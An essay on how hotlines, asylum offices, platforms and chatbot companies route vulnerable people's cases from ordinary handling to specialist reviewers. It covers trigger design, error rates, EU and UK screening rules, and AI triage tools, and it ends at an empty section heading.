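# Routing Vulnerable Cases from Automated Screening to Specialist Human Reviewers

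## What a routing system does and who counts as vulnerable

Child abuse hotlines, asylum offices, social platforms and chatbot companies all receive far more cases than specialists could read, so most cases go through ordinary handling by software or general frontline staff working from standard rules. Ordinary handling can badly hurt some people. An infant cannot contradict a parent's account of an injury, and a torture survivor may fall silent in front of an official. A routing system is the combination of rules, software and staff that picks out such cases and escalates them, which means moving them to a specialist reviewer with training and authority for that kind of case.

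Child welfare agencies in the United States received an estimated 4.365 million referrals (reports of suspected abuse or neglect) in fiscal year 2024 and accepted 47.1 percent of them for a response, according to Child Welfare Monitor's *Child Maltreatment 2024* (2026), a blog's analysis of the annual federal report. The remaining referrals, about 2.3 million, got no child protection response.

### From intake to feedback

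Suppose a day-care worker in North Carolina phones the county social services office about a four-month-old boy with a small bruise on his cheek. The father said at drop-off that he did not know how it got there.

The first stage is intake, when a worker fills in a form and questions the caller in detail. The North Carolina General Assembly's *Child Protective Services Report Intake and Screening Process* (2022) shows this procedure in a flowchart. The next stage is the trigger, which is the fact, statement, score or pattern that causes escalation. The state's Department of Health and Human Services (NC DHHS) publishes its criteria in the *SDM Screening and Response Tool* (2025). Under these criteria, any unexplained injury to a child who cannot yet crawl or walk counts as an abuse allegation, even a bruise that the caller describes as minor. Doctors call this a "sentinel" injury. The same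 bruise on an active eight-year-old would not normally trigger escalation.

The case then joins a queue. Staff in North Carolina choose whether to respond immediately, within 24 hours or within 72 hours, but an abuse allegation must get a response within 24 hours. At the handover, the county assigns the case to an investigator. If the notes leave out the father's answer or the caller's phone number, the investigator has to get that information again. The specialist then decides whether the boy is safe and whether the evidence supports a finding of abuse. In the last stage, feedback, the people who wrote the criteria and those who took the call learn the outcome.

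Other systems have the same stages under different names. The Tennessee Department of Children's Services' *About CPS intakes* describes the process at the state's child abuse hotline. A worker records the call, and two questionnaires produce a recommended track and urgency. A senior colleague reviews both, the hotline assigns the case to a unit, and county staff who disagree can send it back for reconsideration. *The Travels and Transformations of ‘Vulnerability’* (2025), by the legal scholar Luc Leboeuf, describes the process at European asylum offices. Officials screen new arrivals, and signs of youth or trauma can move an applicant from the fast border procedure to the regular one. Specially trained staff interview minors, and court rulings correct the offices' practice. On a social platform, a user's report or a classifier (software that sorts content into categories) typically flags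 a post, and the platform ranks it against other flagged posts. A moderator who specialises in, say, self-harm then decides what to do, and appeals expose some of the mistakes. At a chatbot company, a classifier might pick out a message about suicide and queue the conversation for a reviewer, who decides whether to offer help, restrict the account or alert someone. The company can use these decisions to adjust the classifier. The chatbot can keep answering the user while the case waits.

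Feedback is often the weakest of these stages. Tennessee's reconsideration channel works only for intakes that someone in the county reviews and disputes. If the hotline wrongly closes a call and nobody reviews it, there is no record of the mistake.

### Three reasons to escalate

A system may escalate a case because the person is vulnerable, because the stakes are high, or because its assessment is uncertain. Designers often treat these reasons as one because they can occur together, as with a bruised baby who is helpless, faces possible grave harm, and has an injury nobody can explain. Cases that meet only one condition show the differences more clearly.

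A two-year-old has a faint mark on the leg after a smack, and the parent openly describes what happened. The injury is slight and the facts are clear, but the child's vulnerability brings the case within North Carolina's criteria, which cover any mark from physical discipline on a child who is three or younger or who cannot speak. Age may partly be a stand-in for stakes, since the next smack might do more damage to a small body, and vulnerability generally matters because it makes harm more likely or worse. Vulnerability and stakes are still distinct, because stakes can also be high for someone with no particular weakness.

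A case can merit a second look because an error would do serious harm, even when the applicant is no more vulnerable than others in the same position and the office has no doubts. For example, a healthy adult asylum applicant may have a good lawyer, understand the procedure, and have a file in which every document supports refusal. If the office refuses the claim and is wrong, it will send the person back to persecution and may be unable to undo that.

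A case can be uncertain without involving anyone vulnerable. Suppose two adult friends trade insults in regional slang, and a platform's classifier puts the chance that the exchange is harassment at 50 percent. Nobody is in danger and the worst likely outcome is a deleted joke, so the case should go to a reviewer who knows the slang.

These cases need different reviewers: someone who can assess a toddler, a senior official with the power to stop a removal, and a speaker of the dialect. They also need different triggers for escalation. Low confidence is a convenient trigger because the software already produces a confidence score, but the score measures only the last of the three conditions. Software that escalates on low confidence alone will catch the slang and miss the other two cases. For example, it may classify a 13-year-old's message correctly and with high confidence, even though a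 human should answer it.

### Lists, labels and layers

Medical research ethics has long tried to define vulnerability. *Chasing ‘vulnerability’ across six decades of the Declaration of Helsinki* (Lindholm, Karjalainen and Launis, 2025) says the word typically means a susceptibility to suffer harm or wrong, and that special protection is for people who are more susceptible than usual. It adds that the source may be the research itself as well as the person. EU asylum law has a more practical definition, under which applicants have special needs if they require extra guarantees to use their rights and meet their obligations in the procedure. A routing system can usefully combine the two by treating people as vulnerable if they are more likely than most to be harmed or wronged by ordinary handling, whether the cause lies in them, in their circumstances or in the handling.

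The traditional way to recognise such a person is to use a list of vulnerable groups. *Vulnerability in procedural ethics*, a study of 44 national research ethics guidelines, found that 36 of them give examples of such groups. Children are the most common example, appearing in 80 percent of guidelines, followed by pregnant women and foetuses (64 percent) and prisoners (61 percent). Only 2 percent give examples of people outside institutions who are vulnerable mainly through social or political marginalisation, such as sex workers or people affected by conflict. The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's guide to research on human beings, has moved away from lists. Its 2000 revision named five vulnerable groups, but its 2013 revision named none. The 2024 revision refers to people who may be in a situation of greater vulnerability, for reasons that can be fixed, contextual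 or changing.

The bioethicist Florencia Luna made an influential case against the older approach of labelling whole groups as vulnerable. Luna (2011) argues in *Vulnerabilidad* that such a label stereotypes the group, is very hard to remove, and can lead to stigma and unjustified paternalism. She proposes thinking of vulnerability in layers. A woman in a country that does not respect reproductive rights has one layer, though money and education can let her escape some of the consequences. If she is poor, she has a second layer because she may be unable to get emergency contraception, and she has more if she cannot read, belongs to an indigenous community or lacks identity papers. Being a woman therefore does not by itself determine whether someone is vulnerable. Luna also rejects the claim that all human beings are vulnerable, because treating everyone as equally vulnerable would take special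 protection away from the people who need it.

Luna (2019), in *Identifying and evaluating layers of vulnerability*, turned the metaphor of layers into a procedure. Palk, Bitta and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating assumptions of vulnerability*, apply it to research on psychiatric inpatients. An assessor first identifies the layers, then ranks them by how much harm they could do and how likely that harm is. To rank them, the assessor must find each layer's stimulus condition, the circumstance that turns a latent weakness into actual harm. A psychiatric diagnosis, for instance, exposes a person to harm where people stigmatise mental illness and may do nothing where they do not. The assessor also looks for cascades, which are layers that create or worsen other layers, and normally ranks them highest. Palk and colleagues give the example of a student with an undiagnosed disorder who cannot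 concentrate, fails her course and leaves university. Her symptoms then worsen and she becomes isolated.

Crude labels can misjudge who is vulnerable. Many people with schizophrenia do as well as control participants on tests of capacity to consent, and an inpatient who takes medication regularly and has support may be in a steadier condition than an outpatient. Yet ethics committees sometimes let researchers recruit psychiatric outpatients but not inpatients.

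Leboeuf traces how vulnerability became an administrative category. In the ethics of care, a school of philosophy that treats attention to others as the central moral demand, vulnerability is part of every human life, and the concept is used to criticise how society distributes care. Researchers on migration then used the word to describe what migrants go through. Once it entered asylum law, officials also used it to decide who should receive a particular benefit, which meant excluding others. In two cases about the Röszke transit centre in Hungary, the European Court of Human Rights found that the detention conditions breached the rights of a family with a pregnant mother and young children. It found no such breach for applicants whom it considered no more vulnerable than other adult asylum seekers. Leboeuf worries that a right belonging to everyone could become a favour for those who qualify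 as vulnerable. He proposes securing the rights of all applicants first, so that less depends on the label. In routing, too, people who are not classed as vulnerable lose more when ordinary handling is worse.

He grants that a focus on defined needs is workable and leaves frontline officials little room for arbitrary choices. In practice, though, officials look for what is easy to see. Fieldwork in Belgium, Germany, Italy and Norway found that asylum authorities concentrated on disability, gender and age and overlooked vulnerability that arises from several circumstances together or changes over time.

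Two asylum applicants show why this matters. The first is a man of forty who survived torture in prison and tells his story calmly and in order. EU law lists torture survivors among those who may have special needs, but the list helps him only if someone finds out about the torture. He has no visible trait to prompt the question, and his composure makes him less likely to be recognized as vulnerable. *Vulnerability in the Context of Migration* (Gilodi, Albert and Nienaber, 2022) reports that asylum systems expect refugees to appear powerless and dependent, and that the vulnerabilities of migrant men often go unnoticed.

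A layered assessment considers his fluency and his history separately. He can explain his needs, so he requires no guardian or simplified leaflet. The torture is a layer whose stimulus condition may be the interview itself, with hours of close questioning by an official in a closed room. A cascade could follow, in which distress muddles his account, the official doubts him as a result, and the doubt leads to refusal. To prevent this, he needs a trained interviewer and enough time. Luna's method is no better than other methods at uncovering what he has not mentioned, but it gives staff a reason to ask everyone about past violence, including people who seem fine.

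The second applicant is a girl of 17 who lives with her aunt, attends school and has a lawyer. She qualifies as vulnerable under the list. A layered assessment would find few active layers today and might give other applicants priority. It would also flag her approaching 18th birthday, which the list treats only as the end of a vulnerability. Young migrants lose their protected status overnight when they turn 18, and Gilodi and colleagues connect that loss with homelessness, deportation and poorer access to healthcare. In Italian research they cite, some informants believed the authorities deliberately prolonged waiting times until young people aged out. An approaching 18th birthday is therefore a stimulus condition, and a system can identify it from the date of birth on a form.

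Still, the list has one clear advantage in her case. An official who judges that she is well supported may be wrong, since the woman presented as her aunt may not be related to her. A rule that sends every minor to a trained interviewer does not depend on a busy official detecting a false story. It therefore seems sensible to keep a short list as a minimum guarantee of escalation, add triggers for circumstances that no group label captures, and leave most of the layered assessment to the specialist, who has time for it, because hotline workers and classifiers usually have to produce a decision quickly.

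### When escalation protects and when it intrudes

For the torture survivor, escalation means more time and a better interviewer. If officials escalate someone who did not need it, the mistake mainly takes up an afternoon of a specialist's time. Other escalations are intrusive and do harm when they are needless. When a caller reports a family to a hotline, escalation can lead to a home visit from an investigator, questions to the children and, in extreme cases, a child's removal. When a chatbot conversation leads to outside notification, meaning that the company tells the police, a parent or someone else outside the system, police may come to the user's home.

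Some agencies make their involvement less intrusive by offering more than one kind of response. North Carolina gives most neglect reports a "family assessment" and reserves the investigative track for abuse and selected neglect cases. Many states have a similar alternative response, in which staff assess the family and refer it to services if the parent agrees. Staff don't rule on whether abuse occurred or remove a child unless the case moves to the investigative track.

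People disagree about how many investigations are needless and how much harm they do. Many state legislators, agency heads and advocates argue that a large share of hotline calls concern poverty, and that racial and class bias influences who gets reported. Some states have banned anonymous reports because they consider them frivolous and needlessly traumatic for families. Child Welfare Monitor disagrees, citing research that anonymous reports save children's lives. In Texas, where a ban took effect shortly before fiscal year 2024, referrals fell from 249,283 to 233,112. Either side can cite that drop as support, because the missing referrals may have been malicious calls, reports of children in danger, or a mixture of both.

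Protective escalation has downsides too, though people notice them less. Lindholm and colleagues describe how researchers long kept children, pregnant women and the elderly out of studies to protect them, which arguably left those groups short of suitable treatments. Palk and colleagues likewise argue that excluding psychiatric inpatients can add a layer of vulnerability to the ones it was meant to address. An asylum applicant who gets a more careful procedure also waits longer for an answer. Even so, a system can usually offer extra time or a trained interviewer on weaker evidence than it should require before sending an investigator. If the same trigger leads to both, it will be too strict for offering help or too loose for starting an investigation.

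### Counting the errors

A routing system can make two kinds of error. A missed case, or false negative, occurs when the system leaves a case that needs a specialist in ordinary handling. A needless escalation, or false positive, occurs when it sends a specialist a case that doesn't need one. The invented counts below cover 10,000 incoming cases.

| | Needed a specialist | Did not need one | Total |
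|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Escalated | 160 | 490 | 650 |
| Stayed in ordinary handling | 40 | 9,310 | 9,350 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of all incoming cases that need a specialist, here 200 out of 10,000, or 2 percent. Sensitivity is the share of those 200 cases that the system escalates, here 160, or 80 percent. The other 40 are missed cases. Specificity is the share of the remaining 9,800 cases that the system correctly leaves in ordinary handling, here 9,310, or 95 percent.

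Even with those percentages, 490 of the 650 escalations, about three in four, are needless because the base rate is low. A 5 percent error rate among 9,800 cases produces more escalations than an 80 percent success rate among 200. If the base rate were 10 percent, with the same sensitivity and specificity, the system would escalate 1,250 cases and 800 of them would need a specialist. A queue of mostly needless escalations therefore doesn't prove that the trigger is badly designed.

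Overall accuracy is an even worse guide. The system in the table handles 9,470 cases correctly, or 94.7 percent, while a system that never escalated anyone would score 98 percent and miss all 200 people who needed help. How many needless escalations are acceptable to avoid one missed case depends on how much harm each error does and how many reviewers there are.

All of this assumes that somebody knows which cases needed a specialist, which is often the hardest thing to find out in real systems. Of the American children who received an investigation or alternative response in fiscal year 2024, agencies found 15.8 percent to be victims and recorded 56.2 percent as unsubstantiated. The unsubstantiated cases may still have needed a specialist. Young children often cannot describe what happened, adults may lie, and research cited by Child Welfare Monitor suggests that a hotline report predicts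 later reports and developmental problems almost as well as a substantiated one does. Definitions also vary between states. New Jersey's agencies find 1.2 victims per 1,000 children and Maine's find 15.4, a gap far too wide to reflect differences in abuse alone.

These figures contain even less information about the referrals that hotlines turn away. The share of referrals that agencies accepted fell from 57.6 percent in 2017 to 47.1 percent in 2024. That could mean fewer needless investigations, more missed children, or both. The national counts cannot show which, because they do not record whether a rejected referral was true.

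## Choosing the signals that trigger escalation

A trigger has to rely on signs that staff or software can observe at the time, because the need for a specialist is rarely visible in itself. An official cannot see that a man was tortured, so she has to work from signs such as his date of birth, his questionnaire answers, a scar, a doctor's letter or two missed appointments. Asylum offices use nearly every kind of sign, so they are a good place to compare the signs.

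| Trigger | Finds | Misses | Costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed status, such as being an unaccompanied child | Everyone with that status on file, including people who say nothing | People with no listed status, and children recorded as adults | Disputes about status, and escalation of some people who are coping well |
| The person's own disclosure | Facts that nobody else knows | People too ashamed or frightened to speak | Little staff time, but the burden falls on the person who was harmed |
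| Staff checklist | Visible signs, and facts that people give only when someone asks | Whatever the questions leave out, and people who give guarded answers | Training, interpreters, private rooms and time |
| A professional's report | Injuries and illnesses that take expertise to recognise | People who never reach the professional | Appointments, delay, and arguments about what the report proves |
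| Model score | Combinations of facts across many files, and text that nobody has had time to read | Needs that leave no trace in the data | Testing, loss of privacy, and many needless escalations where the base rate is low |
| Pattern over time | Deterioration, and distress that shows in behaviour | People whose cases close quickly | Harm can happen while the pattern forms |
| Request for a human | People who can tell that ordinary handling is failing them | People who do not know they may ask | Staff time |

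Combining triggers helps only if they miss different people. Suppose two triggers each find 60 percent of the people who need a specialist. If their misses are unrelated, the pair finds 84 percent, because both fail for only 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 percent. If both miss the same people, the pair still finds only 60 percent. Disclosure, checklists and requests for a human all depend largely on the person speaking up, so a system built from those three protects fewer people than it appears to. Combining triggers also increases needless escalations. If two triggers each escalate 5 percent of the people who don't need a specialist, and their mistakes are unrelated, together they escalate nearly 10 percent.

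### What EU law has required since June 2026

The EU's Pact on Migration and Asylum, a set of laws adopted in 2024, began to apply on 12 June 2026. Its Screening Regulation covers people who cross an external border irregularly, come ashore after a rescue, or ask for asylum at the border without meeting the entry conditions. It also covers some people whom the authorities later find inside the country. According to the adopted text on the Council of the EU's website, screening combines identity and security checks with a health check by medical staff and a preliminary vulnerability check by specially trained officials. The officials look for signs that a person might be stateless, vulnerable, a victim of torture or in need of special support. Charities and medical staff may help them, and national bodies that protect children or identify trafficking victims take part where appropriate.

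The word "might" means that the official does not have to establish that torture took place. PICUM's *Analysis of the Screening Regulation* (2024), by a European network that works for undocumented migrants, cites a recital (an explanatory passage in the law's preamble) under which all authorities should report any vulnerability they observe or hear about. A police officer who notices someone flinch while taking their fingerprints can therefore also start an escalation.

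Screening at the border must finish within seven days, and screening of people found inside the country within three. If some checks are unfinished at the deadline, the screening ends anyway and officials refer the person to the next procedure. This is defensible because people may not enter the country during screening and must stay available to the authorities, so a longer search for hidden needs would also hold them at the border for longer. But the regulation does not expressly require the screening form to mark a vulnerability check as unfinished, so whoever receives the form could easily take an empty box to mean that a colleague looked and found nothing.

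Responsibility then passes to the asylum authorities under the Asylum Procedures Regulation. The 2024 text (on EUR-Lex, before the amendments of February 2026) requires officials to look for "first indications" of special needs in the applicant's statements and behaviour, in documents and in visible signs, and to record them in the file at registration. The individual assessment that follows must finish within 30 days. With the applicant's consent, officials may ask a doctor or psychologist for advice. They give priority to people who show signs of torture, rape or other serious violence.

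An applicant with an identified need receives extra support, known in law as "special procedural guarantees". The law does not prescribe the form of this support. For a torture survivor, it could be a trained interviewer, more breaks or a later interview.

Whether an applicant enters the fast border procedure matters a great deal. The procedure can last up to 12 weeks, during which the applicant has not legally entered the country. Ferreira, Dalla and Guth (2026), in *The New Pact for Migration and Asylum*, argue that states can effectively detain people throughout it, with limited access to information and support and shorter deadlines for appeals. Vulnerability alone does not exempt applicants, but the authorities must take an applicant out of the procedure if they cannot provide the necessary support at the border location, or if there are medical reasons, including mental health reasons.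 A similar test applies to the accelerated procedure, a faster examination that can also take place inside the country.

The trigger therefore leads to a second judgement, in which the asylum authority assesses its own procedure and decides whether the border site is good enough. An authority short of space elsewhere has some incentive to decide that a weekly visit from a psychologist is sufficient.

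The law also covers people who disclose a need late. The authorities must review the assessment if circumstances change or a need becomes apparent after they have finished it, and they must stop the border procedure at any stage once an exemption applies. The *Migration and Fundamental Rights Bulletin* (2026), from the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA), likewise treats late disclosure as requiring safeguards, citing rulings in Belgium in 2024 and Austria in 2025 that applicants should not lose credibility because they disclosed their sexual orientation late. Without that protection, the duty to review would do little to help applicants, because the new fact that triggered the escalation could also become a ground for refusal.

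### Age and nationality

Being an unaccompanied child is the clearest example in asylum law of a status that triggers escalation. The authorities must provide a temporary helper as soon as possible and a representative within 15 working days, or 25 in exceptional situations. A representative should normally look after no more than 30 children, or 50 when arrivals surge. Unaccompanied children stay out of the border procedure unless the authorities have serious grounds to consider them a danger to national security or public order.

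Escalation requires enough staff, because a trigger can correctly flag a child's case when no specialist is available to take it. According to *Safeguards for children and applicants with special needs*, an overview by the EU's asylum agency (EUAA), self-declared unaccompanied minors lodged 22,000 asylum applications in 2025, about a third fewer than in 2024. Several countries still did not have enough guardians.

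The other difficulty is that age is self-declared. Many applicants have no reliable papers, and an adult has good reason to claim to be 17. When officials doubt an applicant's age, EU law allows an assessment by professionals from several disciplines, which cannot rely on appearance or behaviour alone. A medical examination is a last resort and needs consent. If the result is inconclusive, or gives a range that includes ages under 18, the authorities must assume that the applicant is a child. In practice, the medical examination may not come last. A 2025 Greek decision requires three assessment methods on the same day, and civil society groups objected that the non-medical ones should come first.

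A status trigger fails when officials record the status wrongly, as has happened in the UK. Border staff there may treat a person who claims to be a child as an adult if two officers agree that the person's appearance and demeanour very strongly suggest an age significantly over 18. The Helen Bamber Foundation, a charity that treats survivors of torture and trafficking, used freedom of information requests to collect figures on local councils' later age decisions. In 2022, councils in England and Scotland decided the age of 1,386 young people whom the Home Office, the UK interior ministry, had sent to adult accommodation or detention. The councils found that 867 of them, or 63 percent, were children.

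The figures show that hundreds of children a year lost the protection of the strongest trigger available. They exclude children whom nobody referred to a council, and the people who were referred probably included the most doubtful cases, so the figures do not give the error rate for all age decisions at the border.

Nationality can send asylum applicants into faster handling instead of escalating their cases. The EU's new rules require an accelerated examination for applicants from countries whose nationals receive protection in 20 percent of decisions or fewer, based on the latest yearly EU average. At the border, these applicants also go through the border procedure. In *When Statistics Replace Rights*, Guth, Ferreira and Dalla (2026) single out LGBTQI+ refugees as especially vulnerable to this rule because many countries with low recognition rates are unsafe for them.

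A country's average success rate can hide a group of applicants who succeed far more often. In a hypothetical example, 100 of 1,000 applicants from one country receive protection, which is 10 percent. Fifty of the 1,000 are gay, and 35 of those succeed. The success rate is 70 percent among the gay applicants and about 7 percent among everyone else, but a rule based on the country's average treats them all alike.

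The regulation makes an exception for applicants who belong to a category for which the national figure is not representative, but an official can apply it only if they know that the applicant belongs to one. A gay man who is not ready to tell a stranger in uniform about his sexuality is therefore put in the faster procedure, which gives him less time to become ready.

### The first five months

Nobody has yet published figures on how many vulnerable people the new screening finds or misses. FRA's *Preliminary medical and vulnerability checks during screening of third-country nationals* (2026), which describes a project begun in September, acknowledges that little information exists on how states carry out the checks and whether they achieve their purpose. National authorities had some time to practise, since operational testing of the screening began in October 2025.

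The first accounts come from charities and describe poor practice. JRS Europe's *The Screening Regulation in Practice* summarises what the Jesuit refugee organisation told an expert meeting in Brussels on 30 October 2026. Its staff had seen officials with too little specialist training identify vulnerabilities late or inadequately, in rushed interviews with too little privacy and interpretation. Identification did not reliably lead to support. Officials sometimes took no account of vulnerabilities that people stated, and some people entered or remained in detention after officials had identified a vulnerability. Charities' access varied greatly between countries and was becoming harder to get.

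PRO ASYL's *Abschreckung, Druck und Rechtsverstöße* (2026) reviewed the first 100 days in Germany. The refugee rights organisation concluded from cases it had supported that officials in airport border procedures do not reliably recognise special needs, including those of children, traumatised people and survivors of gender-based violence. According to early figures it cites, most German asylum procedures since June have been accelerated.

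Both organisations campaign against parts of the new system and tend to meet people for whom something has gone wrong, so their cases cannot be used to estimate how often vulnerable people are missed. Their observations are still good evidence about the kinds of failure, especially since FRA reported in April, before the Pact applied, that many vulnerabilities went unnoticed despite better tools and training. FRA gave the example of trafficking victims, who often show signs too subtle for an initial screening to detect, and mentioned discussions about young Bangladeshi men arriving in Sicily.

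Some older evidence suggests that better checklists help. EUAA's *Comprehensive approaches to identify and support applicants with special needs* (2024) describes a pilot in Romania that introduced standard vulnerability screening from the preliminary interview onwards. The assessment of the pilot found that identification improved. A Romanian refugee charity agreed, but wanted more training on needs that are harder to detect. In Slovenia, however, many applicants left the reception centres before staff could address their needs.

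### Why people stay silent

The Home Office's *Asylum screening and routing* (2024), the UK guidance for officers who register asylum claims, acknowledges that applicants may not disclose sensitive information even when the officer does everything right. An applicant may never have told anyone in authority about her sexual orientation. She may fear officials because officials mistreated her in her home country, or feel ashamed of what people did to her on the journey. Torture and trauma can also affect memory.

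*Impact of sexual violence on disclosure during Home Office interviews* (Bögner, Herlihy and Brewin, 2007), a British study of 27 refugees and asylum seekers, supports the point about shame. Most participants reported difficulty disclosing personal information to officials. Those who had suffered sexual violence reported more difficulty than those who had suffered other violence, and they scored higher for shame and symptoms of post-traumatic stress. They were also more likely to dissociate during the interview, feeling detached from themselves or their surroundings. An official may see such a person as calm, vague or uncooperative. The sample is too small to show how common this is, but the findings are a good reason not to treat composure as a sign that nothing happened.

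An interpreter also hears the applicant's account, and an applicant from a small community may worry that the interpreter knows her family. A woman may be unable to describe a rape through a male interpreter. She may also have no word for what happened that she is willing to say aloud, and the interpreter may translate what she does say into milder terms. According to FRA, Austria's Constitutional Court ruled in June 2025 that a lower court should have granted an applicant's request for a female judge and interpreter in a case about sexual self-determination.

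Fast screening makes these problems worse. On the second day after a sea crossing, a person may not know which of the people questioning them is a doctor, which is a police officer and which will decide their claim. Silence can also be reasonable. People who have seen someone in their centre disclose an illness and remain in detention have reason to think that disclosure won't help them.

These causes suggest changing how staff ask about violence. Staff can tell every applicant that many people have experienced it, explain who will see the answer, and ask again on another day with a different interpreter. Applicants may still not disclose violence, but their first "no" will not be recorded as final.

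### Rule 35 and the detained fast track

The UK, which is outside the new EU system, has also relied on an early screening interview. Screening officers use a questionnaire with adults, while unaccompanied children have a welfare interview. Under the 2024 guidance, officers must note any indicators of trauma and direct vulnerable people to services, but they must not probe the substance of the asylum claim at this stage. This spares applicants a hostile examination on arrival, but a history of torture is often part of the claim, so the officer who most needs to know about it may not pursue the subject. UK practice may be changing again, since in September UK Visas and Immigration's *Single protection interview* (2026) gave staff new guidance on interviews.

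A second trigger, Rule 35 of the Detention Centre Rules 2001, applies to people in immigration detention. It requires doctors in removal centres to report to the Home Office any detainee whose health is likely to be harmed by continued detention, who they suspect has suicidal intentions, or who may have been a victim of torture. A Home Office official must then review the detention, normally within two working days. The official weighs the report against the reasons for detention, so a report does not automatically lead to release.

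From the early 2000s until 2015, these safeguards had to work quickly in the detained fast track, where the Home Office held asylum seekers in removal centres and aimed to decide their claims within days. Screening officers chose people whose claims looked quick to decide. Official policy excluded certain vulnerable people, including those with independent evidence of torture. But few people arrived with a medical report, and the usual way to get one was to see a doctor in the removal centre, so torture survivors were usually already in the fast track before they could get the evidence that should have excluded them.

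The charity Detention Action challenged the fast track in court. In July 2014 the High Court found that, as the Home Office operated it, the fast track carried too high a risk of unfair decisions for vulnerable applicants, chiefly because they met their lawyers too late. In July 2015 the Court of Appeal ruled that the separate rules for fast-track appeals were unlawful. Applicants had two working days to lodge an appeal, and the court held that the timetable as a whole was too tight for fair hearings in a significant number of cases. Ministers suspended the fast track that month, and in a separate case the Home Secretary conceded that the screening process and medical safeguards had left an unacceptable risk that vulnerable people would go through it.

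The Home Office had a questionnaire, a list of exclusions and a duty on doctors to report. All three depended on the applicant telling a stranger about the worst events of his life within days of being detained, so they tended to fail together.

Professionals can also fail to send the reports that the rules require. The Brook House Inquiry, a public inquiry into the mistreatment of people at a removal centre near Gatwick Airport, reported in 2023 that doctors there hardly ever used the Rule 35 report for suicidal detainees. Staff instead monitored those detainees under a separate scheme, which did not make the Home Office reconsider their detention. So few reports from a centre full of distressed people should have prompted questions.

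### Signals that arrive later

Patterns over time and requests from others depend less on a single interview. A reception worker may notice over two weeks that a resident has stopped eating. A lawyer may hear something at a third meeting that the client withheld from officials. The Dutch immigration service has started a pilot in which lawyers and reception agency staff, among others, can request a priority assessment of a highly vulnerable applicant. Greek reception authorities have issued guidance on what staff in each role should do when residents say they intend to harm themselves or others.

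These observations help only if they reach the official who handles the case. Slovakia has updated the information system shared by its migration office and border police to include documents about a person's vulnerability and social situation. Germany lets asylum counsellors report a possible special need if the applicant consents. Some needs therefore go unreported, but without the consent rule applicants might tell the counsellor less.

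Staff are also more likely to notice later signals in people they see regularly. A Lithuanian Red Cross study found gaps in access to vulnerability assessments for applicants who lived outside reception facilities. Patterns also take time to form. If the authority decides the claim in week three, a decline that becomes visible in week five comes too late for the interview, though it may still matter for an appeal.

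An applicant's request to deal with a human, or with a different human, is easy to act on and requires no diagnosis. JRS Europe asks for an alternative to digital procedures for people who cannot use them, and a plain request would be enough to trigger it. Staff should not ask the applicant to justify the request, because the reason may be what she cannot say. Requests come mostly from people who know their rights, so a system should use them alongside other signals and never assume that an applicant who makes no request is content.

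### Where software does the sorting

In both EU and UK screening, trained staff look for vulnerability through questions and observation, while software matches fingerprints and searches security databases. The 20 percent rule uses a statistic to route cases, but officials apply it and can depart from it. No asylum system described so far uses a model score to decide who needs a specialist.

Canada comes closest to automated triage, though for visitor visas and not for asylum. Since 2018 its immigration department has used software to sort visa applications by complexity. The software can approve eligibility for the most routine applications, but an officer still checks whether the applicant is barred from Canada for reasons such as security or crime. Only an officer can refuse an application, so a software error cannot by itself cause a refusal. The software does not look for vulnerable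 people, and applicants it does not class as routine may simply wait longer. Canada's refugee tribunal also has a shorter process for less complex asylum claims, but it selects them by country and type of claim, and staff review the files.

In a pilot evaluated in 2025, the Home Office used a language model to summarise transcripts of asylum interviews. The tool saved caseworkers an average of 23 minutes per case, but the Home Office removed 9 percent of the summaries from the pilot because they were inaccurate or lacked references to the transcript. The tool can affect escalation even though it does not route cases, because a summary might leave out a passing remark that a specialist would ask about, such as "after the police station I could not go home".

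In July 2025 ministers also announced tests of software that estimates a person's age from a photograph, aiming to use it during 2026. The software can distinguish a 12-year-old from a 35-year-old fairly well, but an error of two or three years is enough to reverse the result around the age of 18, where nearly all the disputes lie. An estimate could reasonably prompt a full age assessment, but it would be a weak reason to refuse one.

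The *Guardian* reported in January 2025 that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions was using an AI system to read claimants' letters and emails and move the most vulnerable people up the queue. The department was receiving as many as 25,000 items a day. Correspondence had previously waited weeks before anyone read it, and the software could go through it in a day. The department had not told claimants about the system.

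In the benefits system, a vulnerable claimant has often already disclosed the problem, for example by writing that she has no money for food and does not want to go on, but nobody has opened the letter. Software is well suited to this problem because it can scan every letter and leave the decision to staff. Faster reading would not help an asylum office identify a vulnerable man who says nothing. It would also miss benefits claimants who are too ill to write, and the software may rank someone who mentions "a bit of trouble with the gas" below someone who uses the word "suicide". To judge the system, outsiders would need to know how many vulnerable claimants it left in the ordinary queue. The score at which a letter should jump the queue is a separate choice that depends on how many staff are available to read the letters.

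Claimants may write less openly if they know that software will read their letters. But if the office keeps this secret and they find out later, they may stop trusting it altogether, and a trigger that depends on disclosure will then miss cases.

### A trigger list for one applicant

A hypothetical case shows how the triggers can work together. The applicant, a 26-year-old man, comes ashore after a rescue at sea. Police in his country raped him in custody after they caught him with another man, but he tells officials that he has come to find work. People from his country receive protection in 12 percent of decisions.

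| Day | Signal | Kind of trigger | Response |
|---:|---|---|---|
| 1 | A crew member reports that he panicked when someone locked a door | Staff observation | Note it on the screening form and hold the vulnerability check in an unlocked, private room |
| 2 | He answers "no" to every question and asks where the interpreter comes from | Checklist | Record "nothing disclosed", offer another interpreter and plan a second conversation |
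| 7 | Screening ends before the second conversation | Unfinished check | Mark the check as unfinished and pass that on with the form |
| 10 | At registration, his nationality puts him in the border procedure | Status | Explain privately that the 12 percent figure does not fit everyone, and give examples |
| 17 | He has slept badly for a week and missed two meetings with his lawyer | Pattern over time | Offer a psychologist and postpone the asylum interview |
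| 19 | He asks for a different interpreter | Request | Agree without asking why |
| 24 | With his consent, the psychologist reports signs of serious trauma | Professional's report | Escalate to a specialist, who assesses whether the border site can support him |
| 41 | He tells the specialist that he is gay and describes the assault | Disclosure | Review the completed assessment, reconsider the accelerated procedure and do not hold the delay against him |

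EU law requires some of these responses, such as the review on day 41. Others are design choices, including the wording "nothing disclosed" and the postponed interview, a form of interim protection. The postponement uses up part of the 12 weeks, so the office has to plan for it.

Most of the early signals are weak. Plenty of people sleep badly in a reception centre, and a man may simply dislike an interpreter's accent. The early responses are therefore small, and a needless one takes up an hour of a psychologist's time or leads to a change of interpreter. Nothing on the list requires him to explain himself before he gets help. No single official has to notice everything either, because if the crew member says nothing on day 1, the missed meetings on day 17 still count as a signal.

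He might also never disclose the assault. The psychologist's report would still bring him to a specialist on day 24 and might be enough to take him out of the border procedure on mental health grounds. But officials would not know that he is gay, and they would keep treating 12 percent as a fair estimate of his chances.

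## Setting the threshold when reviewers are scarce

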